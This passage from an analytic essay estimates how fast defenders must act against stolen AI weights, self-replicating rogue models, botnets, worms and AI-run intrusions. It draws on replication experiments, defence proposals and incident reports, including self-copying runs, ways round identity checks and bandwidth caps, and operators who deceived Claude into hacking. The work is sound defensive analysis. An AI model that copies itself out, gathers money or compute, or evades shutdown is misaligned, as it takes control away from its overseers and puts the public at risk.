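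A developer can also reduce the share of its traffic that a thief could use. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a separate server that checks whether the answers leaving the data centre are ones the model would really have produced. In their tests on models of up to 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic remained available to a thief. For a one-terabyte model with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, that stretches the theft from about one day to more than 200. (Their text has "Gb", normally gigabits, but only gigabytes fit the result.)

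The most drastic plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to its work but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from March, would put the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Hardware would cap the traffic out of each enclave, so the cap would hold "even if attempts go undetected". Experiments run by AI models would take place outside the enclaves.

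Companies sometimes need to move a whole model from one data centre to another, and a fast link kept open for this would defeat the cap. Thiergart and colleagues would instead have people carry anything too large for the cap on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which is a serious disadvantage for a company in a race. They count a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and their draft has no measures designed specifically for it, though they expect the measures against spies to cover much of it. The plan also assumes that the weights are much larger than whatever has to leave the enclave, and every advance in compression makes that less true.

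Other defences seem weaker. Brown and colleagues trained a small model so that its weights would be harder to compress, and gained 3 to 10 per cent. They prefer hidden marks in the weights that would let a developer recognise a stolen copy and trace when and where it was taken. That may help in court or in repairing the leak, but by then it is too late to prevent the escape, and the marks don't make a rogue copy run any worse.

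### Who is in time?

Suppose an alarm goes off one minute after the copying starts, and cutting the link takes five seconds once the decision is made. An automated system makes that decision immediately, while an analyst takes an hour, which was Capita's target for serious alerts.

| Size and link | Copy complete after | W | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 GB at 100 Gbit/s | 18 s | None | Neither is in time |
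| 1 TB at 100 Gbit/s | 80 s | 20 s | Only a machine is in time |
| 1 TB at 10 Gbit/s | 13 min | 12 min | Only a machine is in time |
| 1 TB at 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 h | 2.2 h | People suffice |
| 1 TB at 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 9 days | People suffice |

The comparison with missiles is therefore fair when the link is fast and unrestricted, at least if the alarm comes only after the copying has begun. Rinberg and colleagues also allow that a theft could finish before any human could intervene, for instance if an intruder controlled thousands of servers and took a small piece of the model from each. A limit has to apply to the total data leaving the site, because each server's share would look harmless.

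But an automatic block prevents the escape in only two of the five rows, and a permanent limit of 10 megabits a second would do more. At that limit, the terabyte would take nine days on any link, so even the 58 hours that Capita took to quarantine one computer would be quick enough. The 225 gigabytes would take 50 hours, so Capita would have been too late, but a team that met its one-hour target would be in time.

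The limit works without anyone having to make a decision during the attack. It slows every transfer, so it doesn't depend on telling theft from innocent use. But that means it slows ordinary work every day, whereas an automatic block disrupts work only when it goes off at the wrong time. A developer can use both, and has good reason to want the block wherever a fast link has to stay open.

All of this concerns stolen weights. If an agent has broken into outside systems while still running on the developer's computers, stopping it takes seconds. The time people have to do so depends on what the agent is doing in those systems, not on how long a transfer takes.

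### Models that anyone can download

Escape is not an issue for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. A developer can take as long as it likes to decide whether to release a model, but that decision is its last chance to contain it. Afterwards anyone can run the model, modify it and remove its guardrails (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026), and nobody can recall the copies.

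The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag seems somewhat longer in hacking, which matters more for a rogue AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

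AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, that summer. On short hacking tasks it performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks about as well as one released seven months earlier. AISI had earlier estimated the lag at six to ten months. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". These lags are measured between release dates, and a developer may use a stronger model internally before releasing it, so the lag behind the best existing model can be longer.

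Guarding the weights of a closed model therefore delays public access to a model of similar ability by something like half a year. After that, a thief who only wants the ability can download an open model instead. A theft that takes 200 days would be less useful to such a thief, since a free equivalent may be available by the time it finishes. This doesn't apply to a rogue model that is trying to preserve itself, because a different model of equal ability would not be a substitute.

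Bandwidth limits protect only large amounts of data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of the know-how behind AI systems can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A rogue model could likewise send a few kilobytes of instructions to an open-weight model elsewhere to try to get it to pursue the same goals, and a bandwidth limit wouldn't slow that down. The open-weight model would be some months behind in ability, and it would still need computers to run on.

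## How long does it take to gain money and computers and to make copies?

A model's weights are a file that does nothing until somebody runs it. In 2024 METR, an American non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, described what might follow if an escaped model managed to run itself, which it called "rogue replication". Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, credit METR with defining AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such agents would keep running without anyone's authorisation after the task that started them had ended.

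AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: getting hold of the AI's weights, finding money or computers, installing a copy on a new computer, and keeping that computer while people try to take it back. Once the AI has its weights, the other three steps take very different amounts of time. Machines do most of the work of installing a copy, but earning money and keeping a computer depend on what customers, banks and pursuers do.

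### Paying for a computer

Large AI models run on expensive chips called GPUs (graphics processing units), and most home computers have only weaker versions. Air and colleagues estimate that renting one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, costs $1 to $2 an hour. One A100 can run Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters. Each copy would cost $24 to $48 a day, and 10,000 copies would cost $88 million to $175 million a year. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 A100s just to hold its weights, so 10,000 copies would need at least 130,000 GPUs and cost more than a billion dollars a year.

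The AI could do freelance work, commit fraud or steal cryptocurrency. In AISI's tests, models handled cryptocurrency transactions well and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Real people may not reply right away, and companies often take weeks to pay a freelancer. An AI can deal with a thousand people at once, which raises its income but doesn't make any of them pay sooner.

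Suppose that each copy earns $60 a day and pays $40 of it in rent, and that starting another copy takes a week's rent in advance, $280. Each copy could then fund another after 14 days, so the number of copies would double every two weeks. If the copies had to buy machines at $20,000 each, and each copy cleared $50 a day after paying for electricity, doubling would take 400 days. These incomes are invented, and income from crime is uneven. A single theft of $100,000 would cover the first week's rent for about 350 copies, provided someone was willing to rent 350 GPUs to a new customer.

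### Identity checks

Banks and many cloud companies check their customers' identities. In one AISI test, models had to get past a simple version of such a check by producing a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. All of them failed, and some tried to draw the card from scratch with basic graphics software. AISI concluded that a model would have serious trouble using ordinary financial services without human help, although it expected newer image generators to do much better.

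*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms strictly check customers' identities or require proof that they are human. Much of this exists already. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that internet companies have long had to control bots and may ask for more proof of identity as AI agents spread. Like a cap on uploads, an identity check slows a rogue AI even if nobody has noticed it. An automated check takes minutes, while a manual one can take days. But a rogue AI may be able to get around these checks by finding one careless provider or a human accomplice.

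Companies that deploy agents can set their own limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends caps on how many copies an agent may start and how much it may spend in total. A cap stops an agent at any hour, as long as the agent is still using the company's account. If the cap stops an agent by mistake, the only harm is some delayed work.

Some agents could copy themselves in seconds because they don't have to copy a model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents like OpenClaw, explains that a few text files define such an agent, which relies on a model running elsewhere. Copying the files is easy, but every copy needs access to a model. If that model belongs to a company, the company can cut the copies off by closing their accounts, if it can identify them.

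### What the test scores mean

AISI ran seven leading models through RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts would score about 50 per cent. A real intruder may not get ten attempts, since a failed one can alert the defenders.

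Progress has still been fast. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. AISI still thought models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tests are simplified, and a model in the real world would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four in only about 13 per cent of attempts.

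The models were best at getting money and computers, and weaker at installing themselves and keeping access. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

### Less than an hour per copy

Success rates don't measure how long a success takes, so the demonstrations are more useful here. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could start working copies of themselves.

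The same group then tested 32 models, ten times each, and found that 11 could copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The largest models had two hours per attempt, so their successful attempts took less than that. But the researchers had given each model access to the computer it was to copy itself to, so it didn't have to break in or pay for anything.

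Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, added a break-in to the test. They put an agent on one server and instructed it to hack a web application on another, find the login details, and install a complete working copy of the model there. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts in which it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, compared with 2 of 36 for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an Alibaba model instead. Their results show skill at hacking and setting up servers, but not that Claude could copy itself.

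In the most striking run, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, with no human intervention. Each replica had only one further machine to attack, so the run ended with four copies running, including the original. If every copy had kept replicating at the same pace, there would have been eight by then.

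Palisade also built a simulator in which every copy can keep making more copies. With the times and success rates measured for Opus, the simulator produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That is one doubling every 53 minutes. The simulator has an unlimited supply of computers as badly defended as those in the experiment, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

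The computers in the experiment were very badly defended. Each had one easy flaw and no intrusion detection, and kept its login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The instructions also named the machine to attack. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new victim would be far too easy to detect. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too much hardware.

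O'Reilly is probably right about a company with even moderate monitoring. His objection is weaker for businesses that run AI models, because they move large model files every day. The larger Alibaba model in the study is 119 gigabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes 16 minutes and looks much like any other download. In some runs, the agent downloaded the file from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying it from its own server.

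Finding suitable servers to attack is likely to take longer than copying. Few servers on the open internet have the right GPUs, and fewer still have a flaw the model can exploit. Air and colleagues think this search would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test it. The 54 minutes is therefore the time a copy takes to attack and set up a machine that somebody has already found for it.

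Other researchers, from Toronto, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, have since built something similar, a prototype virus described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*. It runs an AI model on the GPUs of the computers it has broken into, and uses the model to work out how to break into more.

### Copies on television boxes

A rogue AI that can't find GPUs might run on less powerful machines. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments with cheap household devices, which are plentiful and often badly secured. It ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters on 15 Android TV boxes working together. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*, a Romanian news report, so the hardware for one copy costs about $825. In a separate test on a small virtual network, one model directed the spread of another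 to all eight available machines in four of five attempts.

Anthropic's researchers suggested that a self-replicating AI might resemble a slow, spread-out "digital slime mold", according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. They also considered a faster kind that would break into data centres, but their experiments did not demonstrate it, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026). Models small enough for household devices could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. Anthropic expected them to do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

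Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work technically interesting but somewhat exaggerated, and said that an AI model running on cheap televisions was no great threat in itself. That seems right for any single copy, but the number of devices is more worrying. Cybernews mentions Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hacked machines controlled by one operator) that included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. At 15 devices per copy, a botnet that size could run 120,000 copies. They would be even slower than Anthropic's, because devices in different homes would have to exchange data over household internet connections, and it isn't clear that this would work at all.

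### From one copy to ten thousand

If the number of copies doubles at regular intervals, going from one copy to 10,000 takes about 13.3 doublings. That would take 13 days at one doubling a day, three months at one a week, or 12 hours at Palisade's laboratory pace.

Defenders remove copies in the meantime. If N is the number of running copies, g the rate at which each makes new ones and r the rate at which defenders remove them, then

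dN/dt = (g − r)N

and the population grows if g is larger than r and shrinks if r is larger than g. The rate g is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time. In the same way, r is ln 2 divided by the time within which defenders remove half of any batch of copies. The logarithms cancel, which leaves a simple rule. The population shrinks if defenders remove half of the copies within less than one doubling time.

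Even slow defenders can therefore shrink a population that doubles every week. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and defenders take five days to remove half of any batch. The population then halves every 17 or 18 days and falls to one copy after about six months. Copies keep reproducing during that time, but each makes fewer than one new copy on average before it is removed.

Air and colleagues argue that copies which appear every 30 to 60 minutes would outpace people who respond by hand. They cite the security company Mandiant's finding that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. If removal followed immediately, that would be fast enough to contain a population that doubles every ten days, but far too slow for one that doubles every hour. But a population can double every hour only while many easy victims are within reach. Once those run out, g falls even if defenders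 do nothing.

The equation is too kind to defenders in one respect. It has them removing a fixed share of the copies, however many there are, whereas a real team can handle only so many cases a day. If the team removes K copies a day, it gains ground only while K is larger than gN, so the population has to be smaller than K/g when the work begins. For a team that can remove 100 copies a day, the deadlines are:

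| Doubling time | 10,000 copies after | Largest population the team can shrink | Time from one copy to that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 hours | 6 | 2½ hours |
| 1 day | 13 days | 144 | 7 days |
| 1 week | 3 months | about 1,000 | 10 weeks |
| 1 month | 13 months | about 4,300 | 12 months |

The last column is the time from the first copy to the last moment when that team can usefully act. Making the team ten times as large gains it only 3.3 more doublings, or three days in the second row and three weeks in the third. Identity checks and better-secured GPUs both slow the copying, which helps much more than hiring.

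### What happened to botnets

Police and security companies have been fighting botnets (networks of hacked computers) for about twenty years, with mixed results. In August 2018, German police began investigating Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software. Police forces from eight countries took over its control servers in January 2021 and used them that April to delete Emotet from the infected machines, but it returned in November.

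In August 2023 the FBI took control of Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and sent them a program that removed it, but Microsoft saw new Qakbot attacks that December. GameOver Zeus was harder to disrupt because its machines passed instructions to one another and had no central server to seize. The FBI and its partners disrupted it in June 2014 by interfering with how its machines found each other, but a simpler version appeared the following month.

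These operations can take years to prepare, but the removal can be very quick, so r in the equation is close to zero for a long time and then very large for a few days. Police can remove machines that quickly because they capture the channel through which the criminals control them. AI copies that each make their own decisions might have no such channel, and defenders would then have to go from machine to machine, or from one hosting company to the next. On the other hand, Emotet could run on practically any office computer with Windows, while an AI model needs either a good GPU or a roomful of television boxes.

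The botnets came back because most of their operators were still free and still had the software. A rogue AI could also come back if a single copy of its weights survived on a disk. That copy could be left unused until the search was over, with no GPU rental or network traffic that could reveal it.

Governments would also have to agree on what they were dealing with. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, people playing the US president's security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind it, since the international response depended on that. Police investigating a botnet have the same problem, which is one reason they take so long.

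### Time to act, or too late to undo?

People disagree about whether this phase leaves time to respond. One reason to think it does is that a rogue AI would be slowed down by having to get money, pass identity checks and find GPUs, and each new copy would give people another chance to notice it. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that Anthropic expects slow replicators to come first and to be a "bellwether" for more aggressive ones. If so, people would have months to secure devices and rehearse takedowns before fast replicators arrived.

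Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, is much less hopeful. According to Futurism, he told the Guardian that we are quickly approaching a time when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, shutting down an AI is fairly straightforward while it is confined to data centres, but tracking it down may be "effectively impossible" if it has spread to personal computers. The paper lists switching off parts of the electricity grid among the remaining measures for researchers to explore.

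Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of a successful response. If success means erasing every copy, it may be too late within hours of the escape, because a single forgotten disk can preserve the weights. No response, even an automatic one, can be sure of acting in time. If success means keeping the number of running copies small, defenders have weeks or months at any doubling time that there is good reason to expect outside a laboratory, and if they let the number rise, they can still reduce it later with more effort. A few hundred copies under constant pursuit would be an expensive nuisance if they were as capable as today's small open-weight models, but might be a disaster if they were far more capable.

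The more serious problem is that nobody may be looking for the copies. If the bills are paid, a thousand rented GPUs running a language model look like a thousand small businesses. If nobody notices them for three months, the population in the third row of the table will already have outgrown the team. Developers also have less reason than before to test for this ability. Air and colleagues record that Anthropic's early safety policy listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stronger protections, and that the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

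The developer is in the best position to give the first warning, because it can discover that the model's weights have been copied out of its systems. Even a warning that comes too late to prevent the escape is very valuable, because the search can begin when there is only one copy. If the number of copies doubles every week, a team that can remove 100 copies a day has ten weeks before they multiply faster than it can remove them. In that time it can find the first copies, warn the cloud companies and get several governments to agree on what to do.

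## How fast does an attack on computer networks spread?

Copying a one-terabyte model takes more than a minute even on a very fast link, and running the copy takes a lot of expensive hardware. An attack on other people's networks can require much less data and hardware. The fastest attacks so far were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine through a software flaw, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. A worm can be a few hundred bytes long and run on an ordinary computer.

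### Ten minutes in January 2003

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and attacked computers that ran a Microsoft database program. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines, but the true number was probably higher.

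Slammer did its damage by sending so much traffic that networks and equipment failed. It carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that airlines cancelled flights, and that the data-entry terminals of the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington, and some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working.

Other worms were much slower. Code Red infected about 359,000 web servers in July 2001, and the number infected doubled about every 37 minutes. In May 2017, WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to turn patients away, but it spread slowly enough for someone to stop it by luck. Each copy first tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address and registered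 it on the afternoon of the first day, without realising at first that this would stop the worm. New infections slowed within hours of the outbreak, but this did not unlock the files on computers already infected.

### Why Slammer was so fast

The Code Red worm had to open a connection to each address it tried, then wait for a reply or give up. Slammer was a 376-byte program that fit in a single 404-byte packet. Any vulnerable machine that received the packet immediately began sending copies to random addresses without waiting for replies, so only the speed of its connection limited how fast it could send them. At 100 megabits a second, one machine could try 10⁸ ÷ (404 × 8), or about 31,000, addresses every second. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed tried 26,000 a second, and the average early on was about 4,000.

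The spread of such a worm follows the same equation as a simple epidemic. If i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

where β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per second at the start. Growth is exponential while i is small. Later, more and more packets go to machines that already have the worm, and the factor (1 − i) brings growth to a halt. This gives an S-shaped curve, which mathematicians call logistic.

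For a worm that picks addresses at random, the growth rate is β = rN/2³², where r is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) was the number of possible internet addresses at the time. With r = 4,000 and N = 75,000, β is 0.07 per second. The doubling time, ln 2 ÷ β, is about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds.

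Starting from one machine, the worm reaches a share i after ln(N × i/(1 − i)) ÷ β seconds. With the measured doubling times, that gives:

| Share of vulnerable machines infected | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 81 s | 7.3 h |
| 10 per cent | 1.8 min | 9.4 h |
| 50 per cent | 2.3 min | 11.4 h |
| 90 per cent | 2.7 min | 13.3 h |

Code Red actually took about fourteen hours, so the formula fits it well. Slammer took longer to reach 90 per cent than the table shows, because after a minute or so its copies were competing for bandwidth. More than half of Code Red's time passed before it had infected 1 per cent of machines. A defender who noticed the attack at 1 per cent still had hours left with Code Red, but about a minute and a half with Slammer.

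Within an hour, many network operators had blocked the port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that Slammer used, which was quick by ordinary standards. The decision was unusually easy because the worm's packets were simple to recognise and little else of importance used that port. The blocks relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, a short commentary from the time, agreed.

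They were right about the response on the day, and Slammer is probably the best evidence for treating some computer attacks like missiles. But Microsoft had released a patch (a correction to the software) about six months earlier, so owners had time to install it, and each one who did reduced the number of vulnerable machines. WannaCry also used a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

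Defenders can no longer count on having much time to patch a flaw before attackers use it. CrowdStrike (2026) found that, in the first half of 2026, 88 per cent of the attacks it saw on flaws with a published working demonstration came within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the first attack on a flaw came, on average, about seven days before the patch. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, the Google incident-response business where Kutscher works, both sell protection against fast attackers, and their figures come from their own customers.

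### A large model cannot spread like this, but its programs can

A one-terabyte model is about 2.5 billion times as large as Slammer's packet. A connection fast enough to send 31,000 of those packets every second would need 22 hours to send the model once. An office database server also lacks the GPUs to run it.

But a rogue AI could write a small worm that doesn't contain the AI itself, or find one that somebody else had written, and release it. The worm's speed would depend on the flaw it exploited and the network, however slowly the AI worked. The slow part would come first, when the AI looked for a flaw that a short message can exploit and tested its program. If the AI did this on its own computers, outsiders might see nothing until the release.

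Switching off the AI after it had released the worm would not stop the worm. But a 400-byte worm has no intelligence and can't react to what defenders do. Slammer kept using the same port after operators had blocked that port. An AI that was still running could release new versions, but each would have to find machines that were still vulnerable.

A worm could spread even faster if its author already had a list of vulnerable machines, because it would not have to try random addresses. In a 2004 paper quoted in *The math behind Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues simulated a version of Slammer with such a list, and it reached 95 per cent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. A defence that has to pass a warning from one network to another could do little in that time. This was only a simulation, however, and somebody would first have to compile the list, which would take a lot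 of scanning that defenders might notice.

Random scanning is less effective today than it was in 2003. Most home and office computers now sit behind equipment that discards unexpected packets, and there are too many of the newer kind of internet address to guess. Attackers can also reach many machines at once by tampering with the small shared components that programmers use to build software. Other computers download the altered components as part of their normal work, so the attacker doesn't have to find them. A criminal group that CrowdStrike calls ALTERED SPIDER compromised more than 300 such components in one day.

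### How soon must containment begin, and how widely?

In *Internet Quarantine*, a paper from the same year as Slammer, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how soon defenders would have to block a worm. Their standard case resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten infection attempts per second from each copy. By the formula above, the number of infected machines would double about every 14 minutes, faster than in the real Code Red outbreak. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept the worm to 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95 per cent of simulated outbreaks.

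They compared two defences, at first assuming that every machine on the internet took part. A blacklist, which ignores all traffic from addresses known to be infected, had to react within 20 minutes. A content filter, which discards any packet containing a pattern typical of the worm, had to react within two hours.

The 20 minutes follow from the equation. In this simulation β is 10 × 360,000 ÷ 2³², or 0.00084 per second, so an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. If the blacklist cuts each machine off sooner than that, the average machine infects fewer than one other and the worm dies out. But defenders have to blacklist every infected machine separately, while a content filter stops all copies of the worm once it recognises one. Moore and colleagues point out that a filter would do no better than a blacklist if the worm kept changing its own code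 so that no two copies shared a pattern.

Faster worms leave much less time to respond. With 100 attempts per second, the content filter had to react within 18 minutes to keep the worm to a small share of the machines (the paper gives 1 per cent in one place and 10 per cent in another). With 1,000 attempts per second, it had two minutes. Slammer made more attempts than that but had fewer machines to find, so it would have spread about as fast as a worm making 830 attempts per second in this simulation. An operator's one-hour response was therefore about thirty times too slow. These limits include the time needed to detect the worm.

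Even an instant reaction fails if too few networks take part. When filters started after two hours but ran only at the edges of three quarters of customer networks, the Code Red-like worm still infected over 25 per cent of the vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers, which also carry other networks' traffic, kept it below 5 per cent.

Filters at the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18 per cent against a worm that made 100 attempts per second, even if they reacted in under a second. Those providers covered about 98.9 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines. If the remaining routes let through 1.1 per cent of the worm's attempts, a rough calculation puts its doubling time at about two hours, up from about 80 seconds. The number of infected machines could still double eleven or twelve times in a day, which would multiply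 it more than two thousand times.

Automatic filters could not stop this worm, but they would slow it enough for people to respond. With infections doubling every two hours, specialists could write a removal tool and operators could find the unfiltered routes. Patching every machine by hand would still be too slow. After Code Red, most owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw, and thousands had not done so six weeks later.

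### Minutes inside a network, weeks before anyone notices

Most intruders enter one company's network through one machine and work their way towards something valuable, as happened at Capita, rather than using worms. Security companies publish two figures on the timing of such intrusions that seem to contradict each other.

Breakout time is the time an attacker takes to reach a second machine. For criminal groups, the average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2026). The company calls this a "65% increase in speed" over the year before, which seems to mean that the earlier average was about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. A one-hour response was fast enough at the older figure of almost two hours in the Capita case. It would now usually be too late, although a response within 15 minutes would still be fast enough.

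The second figure is dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a back door that hides on equipment security software often can't monitor, went undetected for 393 days on average.

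Both figures can be true of the same intrusion, because breakout time measures how fast the attacker moves and dwell time measures how long the defender takes to notice. Suppose an intruder gets in at 9:00 on a Monday and reaches a second machine at 9:29, and nobody notices until the Monday two weeks later. The breakout took 29 minutes and the dwell time was 14 days. W for preventing the breakout was minus two weeks, so even an instant automated decision would have come too late. If the first machine had raised an alarm at 9:00, W would have been 29 minutes, and an automatic quarantine could have stopped the intruder at that machine.

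The two companies' figures also come from different kinds of intrusions, and neither is based on a representative sample of all attacks. Clients often call Mandiant to investigate after something has gone badly wrong, so its cases probably include many intrusions that got past the defences. CrowdStrike's software monitors customers' machines continuously and catches some intruders early.

Mandiant also found that victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of cases, first learned of it from an outsider in 34 per cent, and from the attackers in the remaining 14 per cent. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. In 44 per cent of these cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the ransom note, when it was too late to prevent the damage.

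A third figure measures how quickly criminals who specialise in getting into networks pass the access on to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, and the second group can use them whenever it likes, so the figure doesn't show how soon the second group starts work. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this division of labour appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations. A minor alert is still worth investigating at once, because a much more dangerous intruder may already have access.

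It is hard to tell how much of the recent acceleration comes from AI. CrowdStrike attributes much of it to AI. Mandiant is more cautious and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, because most still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

### When an AI does the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack carried out mostly by an AI. In mid-September 2025 the company detected that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group had about 30 targets and succeeded against a handful. Claude had not gone rogue. The operators had told it they worked for a security company and were testing defences.

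Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work. At its busiest it made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, which no human could match. But the attack as a whole was nothing like that fast. The report gives times for two parts of it:

| Part of the attack | The AI worked for | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
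| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Each step was quick, but there were a great many, and some presumably depended on how fast the target's systems answered. The two parts together took the AI between 3 and 10 hours. The AI also had to collect passwords and move through the network, but Anthropic doesn't say how long that took.

People made the main decisions. They approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, approved the use of stolen passwords, and chose which data to take. A rogue AI wouldn't need these approvals, but skipping them would save only minutes if the operators had been answering promptly. It would save more time at night or if one operator was running many attacks at once. People were also useful for checking Claude's work, because it sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information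 as a discovery. An AI working alone would have to find such mistakes itself or lose time to them.

Anthropic's response took longer than a single intrusion. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims as it identified them. Banning an account immediately cuts off the attacker's use of the AI, even if nobody yet understands the whole operation. But the attacker keeps any access it already has to victims' networks, and there was evidence that the group had handed some of that access to other teams.

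In other tests, a model attacks a simulated network by itself. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

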